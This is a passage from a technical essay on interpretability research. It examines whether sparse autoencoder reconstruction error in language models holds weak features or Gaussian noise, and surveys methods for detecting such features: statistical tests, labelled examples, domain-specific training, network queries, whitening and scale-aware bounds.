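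Some of these signals track the position of a token within its sentence or paragraph, some promote words with a particular first letter, and some affect how confident the model is in its next prediction. The latents Sun and colleagues studied are part of the SAE's reconstruction, so they don't show what is in the error. But they show that activity present on a large share of tokens can carry useful information without being a sum of weak features.

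### Testing the error for Gaussian structure

The closest published measurements of Gaussianity are of activations, not SAE errors. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) measured excess kurtosis in a million activation vectors from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Along random directions, it was close to zero, the value for a Gaussian, as is usual for high-dimensional data. It was higher along the directions of SAE latents and higher still along the directions that ICA found.

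So the activations contain plenty of non-Gaussian structure along the right directions. Liu and Han also rescaled every activation vector to the same length, which removes the extra kurtosis caused by differences in vector length between contexts.

A similar study of SAE errors would be fairly easy to run. With the 247,000 vectors that Engels and colleagues used, the standard error of the excess kurtosis along one direction is about 0.01, which is small enough to detect the 0.03 expected along a random direction when K is 100 and doesn't vary with context. If K does vary, the kurtosis should be much larger and should fall when the error vectors are rescaled to equal length.

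Random directions would not reveal strong features that the SAE has missed, so the study would also need to run ICA on the errors. A missed feature with ten times the background spread, active on one token in a thousand, has an excess kurtosis of about 8 along its own direction. The largest excess kurtosis that a search through 4,000 dimensions would find by chance is roughly 1.3, based on the earlier estimate of 133 standard errors. Running the same search on Gaussian data with the error's covariance would give a more reliable threshold. If ICA found no directions above that threshold, missed features of this strength could not account for much of the error. The result would still be equally compatible with weak features and with Gaussian noise that isn't made of features.

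## Can weak features be found by other means?

Weak features are hard to find from activation vectors alone, but extra information can make them much easier to find. With labels and a known direction, nine examples are enough to detect a feature that would otherwise take about 5 billion tokens to detect. Narrower training text and experiments on the network can also help, though each works only for certain features.

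### Labels

Suppose a researcher has a list of tokens on which a feature is active, perhaps because the text there names a particular coffee shop. The researcher averages the readings along the feature's direction over these tokens and compares the result with the average over a large sample of other tokens. The feature raises the first average by a. With n₁ labelled tokens, the standard error of the difference is about τ/√n₁, so the difference reaches three standard errors when

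n₁ ≈ 9(τ/a)²

For a = τ, this is nine tokens. If p = 0.0001, a sample of 90,000 tokens contains about nine active ones, whereas the skewness test needs 5.4 billion tokens.

The gap is this large because labels let the researcher use the mean, which the feature shifts by a whole standard deviation. Without labels, the feature's only usable signal is a skewness of p(a/τ)³, or 0.0001. The shift in the mean doesn't depend on non-Gaussianity, so it would be just as visible against an exactly Gaussian background.

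If the direction is unknown, the researcher can estimate it by subtracting one average activation vector from the other. The result is the feature's vector, of length a, plus a random error of about τ/√n₁ in each of the d coordinates. The total error has length τ√(d/n₁), so the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about

1/√(1 + (d/n₁)(τ/a)²)

With a = τ and nine examples in 4,000 dimensions, the similarity is 0.05. It reaches 0.71 with 4,000 examples and 0.9 with about 17,000. Showing that the labelled tokens differ from the rest in some direction takes only about 270 examples for a = τ. The squared length of the difference between the averages exceeds its chance value by three standard errors when n₁(a/τ)² = 3√(2d).

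| Amplitude (a/τ) | Labelled examples to detect the feature along a known direction | To detect a shift in some direction | To estimate the direction (similarity 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 27,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 1,100 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 9 | 270 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 67 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that the labels match the feature. If only half of the labelled tokens contain it, the shift is half as large and all the numbers in the row for a = τ rise at least fourfold. If the amplitude is +a or −a with equal chance, the means don't differ. The researcher can then compare variances, which takes about 18(τ/a)⁴ examples along a known direction, or 18 for a = τ and 180,000 for a = 0.1τ.

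A bigger difficulty is that every other feature that tends to accompany the label also contributes to the difference between the averages. Text about a San Francisco coffee shop is also about coffee and San Francisco. A feature with amplitude 5τ that is 20 percentage points more common on the labelled tokens shifts the average by τ, as much as the weak feature does. The researcher therefore needs comparison text that matches the labelled text in everything except the shop.

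The feature is also hard to read on a single token, even when its direction is known. With a = τ, a randomly chosen active token has a higher reading than a randomly chosen inactive one only 76% of the time. Labels can only be used to test for features that someone has already thought of, while SAEs are meant to find features that nobody has listed.

### Text from a single domain

A researcher who can't label individual tokens may still be able to choose text in which the features of interest are more common. If chemistry features are 100 times as frequent in chemistry papers, a feature with p = 0.0001 in general text has p = 0.01 there. The skewness test needs a number of tokens proportional to 1/p², so it would need only 1/10,000 as many.

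But all the chemistry features become more common together, which raises their co-active count K and therefore the background spread τ. The number of tokens needed is proportional to τ⁶/p². Suppose the domain's features supply a share s of the background variance in general text and become g times as frequent in the domain, while the rest of the background stays the same. The number of tokens needed then changes by a factor of

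(1 − s + sg)³/g²

The table applies this to g = 100 and a feature with a = τ in general text, where the test needs 5.4 billion tokens.

| Share of the background from the domain's features (s) | a/τ in the domain | Tokens needed from the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 720,000 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 0.30 | 700 million |
| 100% | 0.10 | 540 billion |

Narrowing the text therefore helps a lot when most of the background comes from features outside the domain, but it makes detection harder when the domain's own features produce the background. It also leaves less text to work with. If chemistry makes up 1% of a 40-billion-token corpus, only 400 million tokens are available. In the third row, a feature that is detectable in the whole corpus is undetectable in the chemistry part.

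An SAE benefits less from a higher p than a statistical test does, because it still has to select latents token by token. The million-latent SAE from earlier has a cutoff of 3.85τ. If p rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and τ stays the same, the share of a latent's firings in which its feature is present rises from 0.4% to 27% for a feature with a = τ. That should help training keep the latent pointed at the feature. But the latent still fires on only 0.2% of the feature's appearances, because that share doesn't depend on p.

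In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) made an early attempt to use narrower text. They started with a small sample of text on one subject, retrieved similar passages from a large corpus and continued training a general SAE on them. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of seed text to build a training set of 13.9 million tokens. After this training, more of the subject's rare words were among the ten words that at least one latent promoted most strongly. The results depended on the choice of seed text. Training repeatedly on the seed text itself improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format.

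They also tested whether the specialised SAEs could help reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was male and every nurse female, then removed the SAE latents that contributed most to that reliance. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. Most of this advantage disappeared after they retrained the classifier, when the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%.

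Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective to put much more weight on the examples with the largest errors. In a small test, this reduced the error on rare words but slightly raised the average error. The change should help with rare, strong features, which cause large errors when they appear, but not with weak features, which add little to the error on any token.

O'Neill and colleagues found that their medical SAEs' gain in explained variance held for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and across SAEs with very different numbers of active latents. The description of their latent for femur fractures predicted its firing perfectly. In a general SAE, the latents active on the same medical text included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". Their descriptions also predicted firing almost perfectly, so the difference was that the medical latents were more specific.

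A more recent experiment shows how concentrated the missing structure is. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) kept a general SAE fixed and trained a second one to predict its error on text from one domain. The second SAE had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. The table shows the variance explained before and after they added it.

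| Domain | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 55% → 70% |
| Russian text | 46% → 73% | 66% → 71% |
| United Nations debates | 69% → 77% | 67% → 76% |

Five extra latents per token removed between 16% and 50% of the remaining error. If that error were a Gaussian spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, the best five of 1,024 perpendicular latents would remove only about 1%. Much of what general SAEs miss in these domains must therefore lie along a few strong directions. Some of it may be a constant offset that all Russian text shares, which one latent could correct by always being active. The 23% to 30% of variance still unexplained could contain many weak features.

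Adding the second SAE changed the explained variance on general text by less than one percentage point. Retraining the whole SAE on the debates raised explained variance on the debates to 85%, but lowered it on general text from 72% to 52%. Researchers can add SAEs like the second one for many domains, but someone has to choose the domains.

### The network's responses

Researchers can also change the activations and observe how the network's output responds. A feature's frequency then doesn't matter, because they can switch the feature on at will. Its natural amplitude matters less, because they can increase it.

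Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves that this can work even with more features than dimensions. The function under study is

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + σ₂(v₂·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x)

where each v is a feature direction and each σ is an unknown function that gives the output's response to that feature. The researcher can choose any input x and receives f(x) with an error of at most ε. The directions may overlap heavily, but the angle between any two must have a sine of at least γ. No response may change faster than a fixed rate L.

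The method finds, up to sign, every direction whose response differs enough from a straight line. It also approximates the whole function within a chosen distance of the origin. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features, the dimension, 1/γ and the other quantities.

Linear responses leave feature directions ambiguous, much as Gaussian sources do. If two features have responses 2(v₁·x) and 3(v₂·x), their sum is (2v₁ + 3v₂)·x. The output depends only on the combined direction 2v₁ + 3v₂, which many other pairs of features would also produce. Nonlinearity in either response breaks this ambiguity, as non-Gaussianity does in ICA.

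Liu's algorithm finds the bends with a Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a sum of waves. A function that varies only along v is a sum of waves that also vary only along v, and these lie on one line through the origin in the space of possible waves. The transform of f is therefore concentrated on n lines, one for each feature. To locate the lines, the algorithm estimates how much of the transform lies in large regions of this space, discards the regions that contain almost nothing, and repeats this on smaller pieces of the rest.

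Choosing the inputs is essential. Liu cites evidence that no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem from random inputs and their outputs, even for simpler functions. A researcher who records a model's activations and outputs on ordinary text has only this kind of data.

The theorem is difficult to apply to a language model. The later layers add up separate responses, but they also combine features. For example, one feature may affect the output only if another is present. All such interactions would count as error under Liu's theorem, which requires the error to be very small at every input. The queries would also include activation vectors that no text produces, and the model's behaviour on these may reveal little about how it normally operates. Finally, a polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. Even if the number grew only as n², 1.3 billion features would take 1.7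 × 10¹⁸ queries.

Still, the result shows that superposition alone doesn't make features impossible to find. Language models' predictions get worse without the part of x that SAEs miss, so the models do respond to it. Researchers don't yet know whether they can trace that response to individual weak features.

### Separating a dense part from a sparse one

Another approach is to use the SAE to model only part of a layer's activations. If the layer contains both sparse features and a dense background, a model with a separate component for each could describe the sparse part better.

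In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a linear path alongside an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The path can pass only 24 dimensions of the activation vector. Adding it reduced the number of latents that fire on a large share of tokens by up to 84%, and the remaining latents identified concepts better at the same sparsity.

Removing the 24 dimensions raised the model's next-token loss 7.5-fold, while removing the 24 directions of greatest variance raised it only 2.8-fold, even though the two sets are geometrically almost identical. Variance is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on a direction. But this dense part is unlikely to be a sum of weak features, because the 24-dimensional path could pass only about 1% of a background spread evenly over the layer's 2,304 dimensions.

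A wider path would capture more of the background, but an unrestricted linear path would simply copy x and leave the SAE nothing to do. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes a way round this. A transcoder predicts a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input, so copying doesn't solve the task. The skip transcoder adds a full linear map to the sparse latents:

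f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The linear map made the predictions more accurate without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. It could capture the combined effect of any number of weak features, as long as the component responds to them linearly. But it would not reveal their individual directions, for the same reason as in Liu's problem.

Context offers a different way to divide the activations. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, use an attention mechanism to predict part of each activation vector from the preceding tokens, and then describe what is new with sparse latents. They found that the vectors for the previous 500 tokens could together account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. (Some of that is automatic, since 500 unrelated directions would account for 12.5% of an evenly spread vector in 4,000 dimensions.)

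If such a prediction removed 80% of the background variance along a feature's direction but left the feature unchanged, the ratio a/τ would rise by a factor of √5. The skewness test would then need 125 times fewer tokens, or 43 million instead of 5.4 billion for the feature with a = τ. This would work only for features that appear unexpectedly, because the prediction would capture most of a feature that stays active throughout a passage, and so remove it along with the background.

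Lubana and colleagues also found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a passage, which supports Gao and colleagues' suggestion that more features are active there. A standard SAE is built on the assumption that the typical number of active features is the same at every position.

### Whitening the activations first

SAE training usually omits whitening, the first step of most ICA algorithms, which gives the data equal variance in every direction.

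Whitening can help with features that are weak only because they overlap with a high-variance direction. Suppose two coordinates have background variances of 100 and 1, and a feature with amplitude a = 1 points halfway between them. Along the feature's direction, the background standard deviation τ is 7.1, so a/τ is 0.14. After whitening, the feature points almost entirely along the lower-variance coordinate and a/τ rises to 0.71. The skewness test would then need about 16,000 times fewer tokens. If the background already has equal variance in every direction, whitening changes nothing.

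Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent from 75.4% to 80.9%, but lowered explained variance from 83.7% to 79.4%. SAEs with an activation penalty showed similar changes, and whitening also improved their results on two tests of removing one concept without disturbing others. TopK SAEs showed no significant change on those tests.

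Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that the explained variance may fall because whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones, so the SAE uses some of its active latents to represent noise. Whitening rescales a low-variance direction in the same way whether it is full of weak features or contains only noise.

Much of the benefit of whitening may come from reducing the influence of a few dominant directions. Delisle and Tan compared whitening with their method of removing the single dominant direction in Qwen 2.5 7B. Whitening reduced the error outside that direction by 39.4%, and removing the direction reduced it by 37.6%. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, while removing the direction lowered it.

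### Treating weak features as noise on purpose

If finding every weak feature is impractical, researchers could instead try to show that the missing ones don't matter for a particular purpose. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme with this aim, based on renormalisation. Physicists use renormalisation to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that gives the same large-scale predictions. For example, they can treat a block of neighbouring atoms in a magnet as a single unit and adjust the forces between units to compensate.

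For a neural network, the researcher would first choose a behaviour to predict, the error they can tolerate and a cutoff between coarse and fine features. Comparing SAEs of different sizes gives a rough idea of what coarse and fine mean here, since a latent for scientists in a small SAE may split into latents for Einstein and Turing in a larger one. The method would discard the features below the cutoff and rank the rest by their effect on the behaviour. If it succeeded, it would also give a limit on how much any change to the discarded features alone could alter the behaviour.

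With such a bound, researchers would not need to identify weak features individually. But Greenspan and colleagues have not yet derived one for a language model, and they expect rigorous results to come first in toy models. They also stress that a feature can be irrelevant to one behaviour and decisive for another, so each bound would cover only the behaviours it was derived for.

The main objection is that features with a small effect on average may have a large effect on rare inputs. Suppose 100 weak features are active and each pushes some output up or down by δ. If the directions are independent, the total is typically about 10δ in size and exceeds +50δ on roughly one token in 3.5 million. But an unusual input could activate features that all push the same way, for a total of 100δ, or activate 1,000 of them at once. An estimate based on Gaussian noise would badly understate the risk on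 such inputs.

Greenspan and colleagues share this concern. They list independence and Gaussian noise among the assumptions that can fail when the inputs change, and they want the bounds to cover improbable but potentially catastrophic changes. However, they consider a probabilistic guarantee the realistic first goal, and such a guarantee may not hold for inputs unlike those used to establish it.

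Some evidence already suggests that the contents of SAE error depend on the text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* tests SAEs trained on web text against its condition for what an optimal SAE can leave out. On computer code, SAEs of several sizes violated the condition, so their errors contained patterns that an SAE trained on code should have absorbed. Patterns judged negligible on web text may therefore not be negligible on code.

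Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing a bound by perturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions and checking that the behaviour barely changes. This test has a similar weakness if the perturbations are random, because they will almost always miss a single sensitive direction. In 4,000 dimensions, a random perturbation moves the activations along any given direction by only about 1/63 of the perturbation's total length. A convincing test would have to search for the perturbation that changes the behaviour most.
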